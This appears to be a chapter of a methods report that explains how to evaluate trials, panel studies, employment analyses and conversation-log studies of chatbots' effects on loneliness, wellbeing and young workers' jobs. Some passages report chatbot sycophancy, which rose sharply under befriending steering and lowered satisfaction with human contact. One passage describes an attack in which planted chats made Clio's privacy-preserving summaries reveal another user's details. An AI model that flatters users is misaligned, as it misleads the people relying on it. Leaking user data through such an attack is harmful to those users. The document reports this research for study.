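Zhao and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI websites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The extension could not detect the use of other assistants on phones, so the researchers also asked participants about it. Of those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had kept fully to the ban.

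In an *intention-to-treat* analysis, researchers compare everyone according to the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed the rules. Dropping the people who broke the rules would make the groups less comparable, because someone who uses ChatGPT despite being told not to may be busier or more isolated than someone who complies.

This usually understates the effect of following the instructions. Suppose that giving up AI lowers a person's loneliness by 2 points, but only 80% of the group gives it up. The group's average falls by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. Dividing 1.6 by 0.8 recovers the 2 points, as long as the instruction had no effect on the people who ignored it. The same calculation for the loneliness result gives 0.10 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.12 SD. That is probably too high, because someone who used AI once in the two weeks counts as having broken the ban but may have got most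 of its effect.

### Participants who leave

Dropout is most likely to bias results when one group loses more participants than the other. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Pay may explain the gap, since the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for keeping to the ban and the one-day group earned $5.71.

Uneven dropout can make a ban that does nothing appear to reduce loneliness. Suppose each group starts with 100 people and its average loneliness stays the same. People whose social lives are improving get bored with the surveys and leave, and their loneliness has fallen by 3 points on average. If 14 people leave the two-week group, the remaining 86 must have become lonelier by an average of 14 × 3 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.5 points. If 26 leave the one-day group, the remaining 74 must have become lonelier by an average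 of 26 × 3 ÷ 74 ≈ 1.1 points. The ban would then appear to have reduced loneliness by 0.6 points. With a standard deviation of 10, that is 0.06 SD, more than half of the effect that the researchers reported.

This example is invented. The researchers found similar results when they gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, but weighting can't correct for a friendship that began in the second week and that nobody asked about.

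### Many outcomes at once

A *p-value* is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. Researchers usually call a result significant if this chance is below 5%, so about one in 20 tests of treatments that do nothing will give a false alarm. A team that tests 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups runs 48 tests and can expect two or three false alarms if the treatment does nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 91%.

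Researchers can correct for this by setting a stricter standard the more tests they run. Such a correction raised the p-value for in-person contact in the deactivation study from 0.019 to 0.037. The researchers did not correct the loneliness result (p = 0.028) because they had registered it as a separate prediction.

Under the guidelines, that result would count as suggestive at best. For new claims about AI's effects, they recommend a significance threshold of 0.005, on the grounds that early false positives would mislead a young field. A regulator considering a cheap precaution might reasonably act on weaker evidence.

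### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants who give up ChatGPT for two weeks can guess that the researchers expect a change, and may report one to be helpful. Zhao and colleagues gave the control group a one-day ban partly for this reason, so that both groups would feel they had taken part in the experiment. The ban can't have removed the problem entirely, because participants know whether they have gone without AI for one day or fourteen.

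Researchers can check self-reports against behavioural records. Two weeks after the ban, the two-week group said they were spending much less time with AI than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference between the groups. The records covered fewer people and only one product, so the self-reports may still be accurate, but the discrepancy suggests some caution about the same people's reports of how sociable they had become.

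Participants find it harder to guess a study's purpose when it compares two versions of a chatbot, since everyone has a chatbot and each person sees only one version. Researchers can also ask people at the end what they thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly account for the effect.

### Models that change during the study

A company may update its chatbot halfway through a trial without telling the researchers. The comparison is still fair if both groups use the same product on the same dates, but the result then applies to a mixture of two models. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model that nobody else could alter. However, it was much smaller than the leading commercial systems of the time, and people may respond differently to those.

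### How many people a trial needs

The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% threshold for significance. To compare two equal groups, they need about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 is how many standard errors from zero a result must be to count as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass that cutoff 80% of the time, and the 2 accounts for chance variation in both groups' averages. With the stricter significance threshold of 0.005, 2.81 replaces 1.96 and the formula becomes 26.6 ÷ d².

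| Effect to detect | People per group, 0.05 threshold | People per group, 0.005 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 SD | 98 | 166 |
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 296 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 | 666 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 2,660 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 10,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. Testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of people, such as novices and experts, also takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself.

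When nobody knows what size of effect to expect, the guidelines suggest planning for 0.3 to 0.4 SD. That seems too optimistic for loneliness. Zhao and colleagues planned to detect 0.3 SD and found 0.10. A trial that followed the guidelines, with 300 people per group, would probably miss an effect that small. Researchers would do better to decide on the smallest effect worth knowing about, then either fund a trial large enough to detect it or admit that their trial can't answer the question.

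Measuring people at the start of a trial greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.8, the first scores account for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the last, so the researchers need only 36% as many people. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD, they need about 141 people per group instead of 393.

Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. If the true effect is 0.1 SD and a trial can reliably detect only effects of 0.3 SD or more, the estimate will usually reach significance only when chance has pushed it upwards. A barely significant effect in such a trial will probably look smaller in a larger replication.

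### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues tested whether a chatbot affects people differently when it sounds more human, and whether the topic of conversation matters. They randomly assigned people to one of three modes: text, a neutral voice or an expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how historical events shaped modern technology) or anything they chose. Participants were supposed to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers used the questionnaires described earlier to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

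The three modes and three kinds of topic make nine combinations, with about 981 ÷ 9 = 109 people in each. By the formula above, a comparison of two combinations could reliably detect a difference of √(15.7 ÷ 109) ≈ 0.38 SD. Combining the topics gives 327 people per mode, enough to detect 0.22 SD. Adjusting for starting scores, as Fang and colleagues did, would make smaller differences detectable in both cases.

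The effects they reported were much smaller. After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people who used voice ended the trial about 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so this difference is about 0.05 SD. Even if first and last scores correlated at 0.9, a trial would need around 1,200 people per group to detect it reliably. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but less dependent on the chatbot. Because these differences are so small, they should be replicated before anyone bases a product's design on them.

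Adjusting for time causes a further problem because the mode affected how long people talked. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Comparing people who talked for six minutes in each mode therefore means comparing ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. Random assignment did not make these groups alike, so the apparent advantage of voice might come from whatever made those text users so keen.

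The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation, because the trial randomised the mode and the topics but let people choose how long to talk, which ranged from about 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonely and turned to ChatGPT for company. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for a break-up during the trial.

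The deactivation study offers some evidence against the simplest causal reading, that long hours with AI make people lonely. If that were true, people who used AI most each day should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. Both findings rest on users' own estimates, and we can learn little from either about people who talk to a chatbot for most of the day.

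Attrition is another reason for caution, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) were included in the results. The researchers excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, used the wrong mode or returned surveys late. These rules ensured that the remaining participants received roughly the intended dose, but they would also have excluded anyone who stopped because the conversations made them miserable.

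### A month with a chatbot that seeks friendship

Kirk and colleagues kept far more of their participants. Of the 1,996 British adults who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, with no sign that any version of the chatbot made people more likely to drop out. The researchers made the chatbot more befriending or more reserved by using a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A multiplier sets the strength of the push, and they used five settings, from strongly reserved to strongly befriending.

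The researchers steered the models instead of using written instructions, which are easier to set up but which users can override by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In their tests, simulated users asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of friendliness, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. In a month-long trial with instructed chatbots, participants could have gradually made the cold versions warm and erased the difference under study.

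People felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to the befriending versions than after talking to the reserved ones. This benefit shrank by about 0.12 points per session, or a little over 2 points across the month. By the end, the researchers detected no difference in emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or in social health. Yet people with the befriending versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

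Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings or British politics. At the end of the month, the feelings group had slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 SD. But the emotional conversations may not have done harm. The researchers had recruited another 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, and compared with them, the politics group had better emotional health and the feelings group was no different. Because these people were recruited separately rather than randomly assigned, they may have differed from the other participants to begin with.

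The steering vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. Across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the reserved end to 89% at the befriending end. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating flattery. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either went without the study's AI or talked every other day to a version that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. All three versions had the same instructions about tone. People with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent no less time with other people.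 The researchers' plan listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so it is a good candidate for the main outcome of a follow-up trial.

### Three weeks with Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, with playing word games. Half the participants used Replika for at least ten minutes a day, and the others played Wordle, Connections and a mini crossword. Both activities involve typing words alone on a device, so a difference between the groups would be more likely to come from the conversation than from screen time or the daily routine.

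The researchers were unusually effective at getting participants to do the task regularly. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session for a researcher to check, and earned bonuses for doing the task more often. On average, they did it 6.6 days a week. Of the 183 participants, 155 finished the study, split almost equally between the groups.

The groups showed no significant difference in loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a greater wish for company, support or someone to talk to, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. People who saw Replika as more human-like tended to think it had helped their relationships, but their scores on the social health questionnaire didn't support this. They may have noticed a change that the questionnaire didn't detect, or people who liked the chatbot may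 simply have given it credit.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. Replika was less habit-forming than the word games for these people, but they had not sought out a companion. People who download one because they are lonely might find it harder to stop.

### Why the results differ

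| Trial | What it compared | Length | Result for loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text and voice, and three kinds of topic | 4 weeks | Very small differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | Befriending and reserved chatbots | 4 weeks | No detectable difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 3 weeks | No detectable difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | 2 weeks | Less lonely after two weeks without AI |

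These results can all be true because the experiments tested different changes. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's friendliness but gave everyone a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues removed a tool that people already used in their daily work, while the Replika trial gave ten minutes of chat to people who mostly hadn't asked for it. People who lost the tool may have taken their questions to colleagues instead, but there is no reason to think ten minutes with Replika kept people from talking to their colleagues.

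An AI app can also be designed to encourage people to connect with each other. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, with students at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among students who had the app. They also reported more positive feelings by the sixth week (0.33 SD). The researchers suspect that the app worked partly by encouraging students to do things like thank a friend. They used an intention-to-treat analysis, which included students who barely opened the app.

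The trials are therefore weak support for any general claim that AI makes people lonely or relieves loneliness. The effect may depend on whether a product replaces contact with people or prompts it. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of the same assistant, one of which sometimes suggests asking a colleague.

### What a null result rules out

Neither the Replika trial nor the trial by Kirk and colleagues found a significant effect on social health, but the Replika trial is weaker evidence that the effect is small. It had about 78 people in each group, so a simple comparison has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 SD on either side of the estimate. Even if the groups had the same average score, the data would be compatible with an effect three times as large as the one in the deactivation study, in either direction.

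Kirk and colleagues estimated the difference in emotional health at 0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. With about 800 people on each side of the comparison, the interval would normally extend about 0.10 either way. Adjusting for starting scores probably accounts for most of the extra precision. If researchers had decided beforehand that an average effect below 0.1 SD was too small to matter, they could use this result, but not the Replika result, to rule out an average effect large enough to matter.

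Even so, a narrow interval around zero describes only the average effect, so it doesn't rule out large harm to a small share of users. If a chatbot makes 5% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just inside the interval.

Kirk and colleagues looked for such a minority by tracking each person's ratings over time. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people given a befriending version instead of a reserved one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.025), but it gives companies a reason not to treat a null average effect as proof that nobody was harmed.

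### Consent and protection

A trial that tests whether a chatbot is harmful exposes some participants to the suspected harm. Participants should know that they will talk to an AI, what the researchers will record, who will read it and that they can leave at any time. The guidelines recommend separate consent for each use of the data, no pre-ticked boxes, and questions to check participants' understanding. If researchers have to hide the purpose of the trial, an ethics board should approve this beforehand and the researchers should tell participants the real purpose afterwards.

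Asking for consent in advance can distort what a study measures, since people may confide less if they know someone will read their chats. Guingrich and Graziano asked for the Replika conversations only at the end of the trial, so participants could chat naturally and still refuse to share them. They also told participants not to reveal sensitive or identifying details to the chatbot. In the ChatGPT trial, participants explicitly consented to the researchers analysing their conversations, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the data to MIT.

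The ChatGPT trial paid participants $100 for completing the study. A large payment at the end reduces attrition, but may keep a distressed person talking to a chatbot for another two weeks. Paying people for each week they complete, even if they later leave, lowers that risk.

Fang and colleagues listed sources of mental health support in the consent form and after every survey. They also watched for extreme use and saw none. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could press a "Report Harm" button to end any conversation and alert the researchers. They also received weekly information about the subjects they discussed and, at the end, an explanation of the study and advice about relationships with AI.

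People pressed the button only for technical problems, which is reassuring. But even if none of about 2,000 people suffers a serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, a product with 100 million users would seriously harm 150,000 of them. People who are becoming attached to a chatbot, or starting to believe its flattery, may also be especially unlikely to report it.

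It is better to include some people with a mental illness in a smaller study, with a clinician on call, than to exclude them all. Excluding them would make a trial safer, but researchers would not learn how chatbots affect the people they most need to protect. Conversations should start short and get longer only if nobody gets worse. The researchers should write down in advance which scores or statements will trigger a call to a participant, and how many serious problems will end the trial. They should also ask the treatment and control groups about harm in the same way, because some people will have a bad month whether or not they talk to a chatbot.

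## Comparing groups when random assignment is impossible

The longest trials in the previous section lasted six weeks, but many people have used chatbots for years. Researchers running a three-year trial would struggle to keep the control group away from AI, and the chatbot they were testing would be out of date by the end. No ethics board would let researchers choose at random which children grow up with an AI companion. An experiment inside one company can't show what AI does to a whole labour market, because a graduate one firm rejects may find a job at another.

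To study these effects, researchers compare people or jobs that already differ in how much contact they have with AI. But they usually differ in other ways too.

### Lonely people may seek out chatbots

Suppose a survey finds that chatbot users are lonelier than other people. Chatbots may have made them lonely, or they may have started using chatbots because they were lonely. The second possibility is *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. A third factor, such as a divorce, could also make people lonely and give them more free time to use chatbots. This is *confounding*, and it can create a large gap between the groups even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

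Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 have recently separated from a partner, and a chatbot that has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Separated people average 60 points on a loneliness scale, and the others average 40. Half of the separated people use the chatbot, and a tenth of the others do.

Users: (100 × 60 + 80 × 40) ÷ 180 ≈ 51

Non-users: (100 × 60 + 720 × 40) ÷ 820 ≈ 42

Users are 9 points lonelier even though the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness. The gap disappears if the researchers compare separated users only with separated non-users, and other users only with other non-users. Researchers can use statistical models to *adjust* for many such factors at once, but only for those they measured. The link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial has the same weakness, since people chose how long to talk.

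Effects in opposite directions can also hide each other. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who talked to AI for social purposes. People with closer bonds to the AI were much more likely to feel that the relationship met their need for care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. These bonds may barely affect loneliness, or lonely people may form closer bonds, which then make them less lonely, so that the two effects nearly cancel out. A survey taken once can't show which explanation is right.

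### Following the same people for a year

A *panel study* surveys the same people at least twice, which can help show what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. About 12 months later, it surveyed 439 of them again.

People who used the app intensively at the start tended to be intensive users a year later, and also to confide in it more and use it more for companionship. Those who were using it intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being than their first scores would predict. Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with each other. For each extra standard deviation of chatbot use, people spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. For each extra standard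 deviation of time in person, well-being was about 0.14 SD higher. Multiplying the two gives the size of the proposed pathway:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact with people mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but by their own figures, reduced in-person contact accounts for only a little over a quarter of the link. It does not explain the remaining −0.06 SD. That estimate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074), which doesn't mean it is zero.

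The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to the app more. Use at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. When the researchers simulated people's use at points between the surveys, the link weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. We would expect this if low mood were driving chatbot use, but it would also fit a harm that wears off quickly.

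### What the missing participants could change

The Character.AI study lost 743 people, or 63%, between its two surveys. This was mostly because nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. To protect participants' anonymity, the researchers had collected no contact details, so they couldn't reach these people another way.

The people who returned for the second survey had lower well-being at the first survey and used Character.AI less intensively than the original sample. They were also more likely to be single (51.9%, compared with 40.6%). Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but part of that drop must come from the change in who was answering.

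Researchers can adjust for differences they measured at the start. Adjusting is harder if people's chance of returning for the follow-up survey depends on how their year went. Suppose 600 heavy users and 600 light users begin a study, and half of each group becomes less happy during the year, so chatbot use makes no difference. Some heavy users whose lives improve find a job or a partner and stop answering online surveys.

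| | Started | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who became less happy | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| Heavy users who did not | 300 | 87 (29%) |
| Light users who became less happy | 300 | 111 (37%) |
| Light users who did not | 300 | 111 (37%) |

Overall, 37% return, as in the real study. Among those who return, 61% of heavy users have become less happy, compared with 50% of light users. That is a correlation of about 0.11, at least as strong as the link Zhang and colleagues found. Heavy and light users return at the same rate, so comparing their return rates would not reveal the problem. If the 45% and 29% were swapped, heavy use would appear to protect people.

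Zhang and colleagues tried to account for this with a *Heckman correction*, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The method is most convincing when it uses a factor that affects whether people return but is unrelated to how they fare. Their best candidate was the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted whether they came back. But people who do hundreds of paid online tasks may also spend more time at home alone, which could affect how they fare. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from factors they didn't measure.

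Suh and colleagues kept more of their participants. They returned to 149 people who had completed the five-week trial of emotional chatbot use in 2024, and 114 of them (76.5%) took another survey a year later. But 74% of the people who dropped out had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. The dropouts were also younger and more impulsive. A study of problematic use can therefore keep most of its participants and still lose many of the people most relevant to its question.

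The study surveyed people in three waves but measured problematic use only in the last. People who said in 2024 that they used AI to escape stress or for company scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use in 2025. Some of them may already have had a problem in 2024, and it may have shaped their reasons for using AI. Suh and colleagues propose that emotional use explains the link, but they also measured that only in 2025, and they acknowledge that they can't establish which came first. Extra waves help most when researchers repeat the important questions in each one.

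Suh and colleagues could also make one randomised comparison, because the original trial had assigned some people to talk to a chatbot about their feelings. A year later, these people did not differ significantly from the others in problematic use or loneliness. But with groups of 69 and 45 people, the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 SD or more.

### Comparing changes

Economists can't follow every worker in a country closely, but they can compare how groups of jobs change over time. The method is called *difference in differences*. Suppose employment in jobs exposed to AI falls from 100 to 90 after chatbots arrive, while employment in other jobs falls from 100 to 98:

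(90 − 100) − (98 − 100) = −10 − (−2) = −8 points

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a mild recession. Fixed differences between the groups, such as higher pay in one, also cancel out. The remaining 8 points are AI's effect if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption called *parallel trends*. If rising interest rates would have cut exposed jobs to 94 even without AI, AI's effect is only −4 points.

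Nobody can see what would have happened without AI, so the assumption can't be proved, but researchers can look for evidence against it:

- They can check how the groups moved before AI arrived. If exposed jobs were already losing 2 points a year relative to the others, three more years of the same would account for 6 of the 8 points.
- They can repeat the calculation with a false starting date, such as two years before ChatGPT. The answer should be close to zero.
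- They can repeat it for workers whom AI should have affected much less. If those workers show the same gap, the cause is probably something else that hit the whole occupation.

Passing these tests doesn't prove the assumption. Two groups of jobs can follow similar trends for a decade and then diverge because of an unrelated event that occurs around the time AI arrives.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

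In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how readily language models could do each occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

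Employment in the exposed jobs stood at 89 but would have reached 110 if it had kept pace, so the difference in differences is −21 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19% shortfall, because 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81.

Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. This counts against explanations that would affect everyone in an occupation, such as falling demand for software. It is weaker evidence against a general slowdown in hiring, which hurts first-time job seekers most. Hiring did slow across the economy after 2022, and the gap among young workers comes from fewer hires, not more departures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against the possibility that a slowdown hit exposed occupations harder because more of their workers start after university, at 22 or later.

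The check on earlier trends is less reassuring, because more and less exposed jobs had also moved apart before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. By November 2022 the more exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position, and they have since fallen below it, so the later decline isn't just a return to normal. Still, the earlier movement shows that these groups can diverge for reasons other than ChatGPT.

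Education raises the most serious doubt. In a longer-running sample of firms, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halved the fall to 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19.5-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. If graduates have had a difficult few years for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjusted figure is better. But if AI is replacing the work graduates do, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the study, that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

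Similar data from France show a fall in hiring without a clear fall in employment. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

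A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused Canada's decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Institut du Québec (2026), a think tank, found that employment in Quebec had fallen in the occupations it had classed as vulnerable to automation, but did not establish that AI was the cause.

### Why the answers differ

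Some of these studies measure *exposure* by rating what AI could do, while others record what people use it for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did both, using data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the second. Employment of young people fell in the occupations where people most often had Claude do tasks for them, but showed no such pattern in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work. A study that put both kinds of occupation in one "exposed" group could miss the decline.

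The French comparison of firms uses another measure, firms' own reports of how intensively they use AI. This lets researchers distinguish users from non-users within an industry. However, growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, and their growth could conceal any jobs that AI replaced.

The choice of comparison group matters because exposed jobs tend to be desk jobs. *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026), which covers the Banque de France's figures, points out that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home makes employers less keen to hire young people. A researcher who compares programmers with nurses could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. In the US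 data, adjusting for remote work reduced the 18-point gap only to 15 points, so remote work probably isn't the main explanation there.

The comparison group may also gain the workers that the exposed group loses. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and five who would have had exposed jobs take jobs in the comparison group instead. Employment is then 95 in exposed jobs and 105 in the others, so the difference in differences is −10 points, although only five people are in different jobs and nobody is out of work. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, so the 19% shortfall does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of young people's jobs.

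The choice of *outcome* can change a study's conclusion even when everyone agrees on the facts. A firm with 100 employees might normally lose 20 people and hire 20 each year. If it cuts hiring to 15, and only 15 people leave because jobs have become scarce elsewhere, hiring falls by 25% but the firm still has 100 employees. Something similar may have happened in France. In such a case, a study would correctly report serious harm to young people if it measured hiring, and no effect if it measured headcount.

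Results also depend on which firms are in the sample. ADP's data overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap for young workers is larger in them than in national surveys. The national surveys deserve more weight in estimating how many young Americans are affected, even though their smaller samples make the estimates less precise.

### When to trust such a study

| What to check | More trust | Less trust |
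|---|---|---|
| Timing | Researchers measured the outcome before and after people's contact with AI changed | They measured AI use and the outcome together |
| Missing people | They traced some of the dropouts and found out how they had fared | They only compared dropouts' starting scores |
| Earlier trends | The groups moved together for years beforehand | The data begin when the technology arrives |
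| Unaffected groups | People with little reason to be affected show no effect | Nobody checked |
| Definitions | Several reasonable measures of exposure give similar answers | The result depends on one measure |
| Size | The effect is too large for plausible bias to explain | A slight difference in who returned could produce it |

The US study of young workers does better on these checks than the Character.AI panel, mainly because it has records over a long period and compares young workers with older ones. The study also reports results that weaken its case, including the one on education, so readers can judge how much the findings depend on each choice.

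Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when the studies have different weaknesses. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK. If these studies all compare desk jobs with other jobs, they could all be wrong for the same reason. A study of similar firms that adopted AI at different times would be a better test, provided the firms' reasons for adopting it had little to do with their hiring plans.

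## Measuring harm and benefit in records of real conversations

Chatbot companies keep records of what their users and chatbots write to each other. These logs cover far more people than a survey or trial can, and they don't depend on anyone's memory. They also include use as heavy as Allan Brooks's, which a trial couldn't ethically assign. But logs contain only the conversations, so researchers have to infer from the text how the chatbot affected the user.

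### From conversations to a rate

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its users show signs of emotional dependence in a given week.

1. It defines the category, including borderline cases such as a novelist whose character is in love with a chatbot. It also decides whether to count messages, conversations or users.
2. It draws a random sample and notes which languages and products the sample leaves out.
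3. At least two people label some conversations by hand, and the company checks that they agree more than chance would explain. They need extra examples of rare categories, because a random thousand conversations may contain none.
4. It builds a classifier, which nowadays is usually a language model with written instructions, and improves it on some of the labelled conversations.
5. It tests the classifier on the rest. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier catches. *Specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true.
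6. It runs the classifier on the whole sample, corrects the result for the classifier's errors and reports a range.
7. It publishes totals and summaries of large groups, and no individual conversations.

The same records can give rates that differ tenfold, depending on whether researchers count users or conversations. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, and one person shows dependence in one conversation, the rate is 0.1% of users but 0.01% of conversations.

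The same steps work for benefits, such as users reporting that they took a chatbot's advice to ring a friend. But benefits are easier to miss, because someone who got the help they needed may close the app without saying so.

### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and no team could read millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic uses language models to read conversations instead. One model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

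Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Recognising that a conversation is about cooking is much easier than recognising that a user has started to believe something false, so each new category needs its own test.

Clio's privacy protections come with no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA* and showed that someone who plants carefully written chats can make the summaries reveal another user's details. Anthropic questioned how practical the attack was but acknowledged the risk, and an outside audit it commissioned failed to identify any users. Other systems, such as *SHIP* (2026), use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that the published results would be almost the same without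 any one person's data. Privacy protections also make rare harms harder to find. If a system discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, a new kind of harm that has affected 20 people will not appear.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

To study emotional use of chatbots, Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers. Five checked whole conversations for broad signs such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 checked for specific signs, such as the chatbot calling the user "sweetie", but ran only if a related broad classifier had flagged the conversation. This saves a lot of computing, but it misses specific signs in conversations that the related broad classifiers fail to flag.

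OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. The full paper reports about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation, so the figure of nearly 40 million seems to count each conversation many times.

Most conversations contained no emotional signs. Phang and colleagues then examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature who spoke mainly English. Most of these users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a small number did so in more than half. The researchers therefore recommend studying the heaviest users separately.

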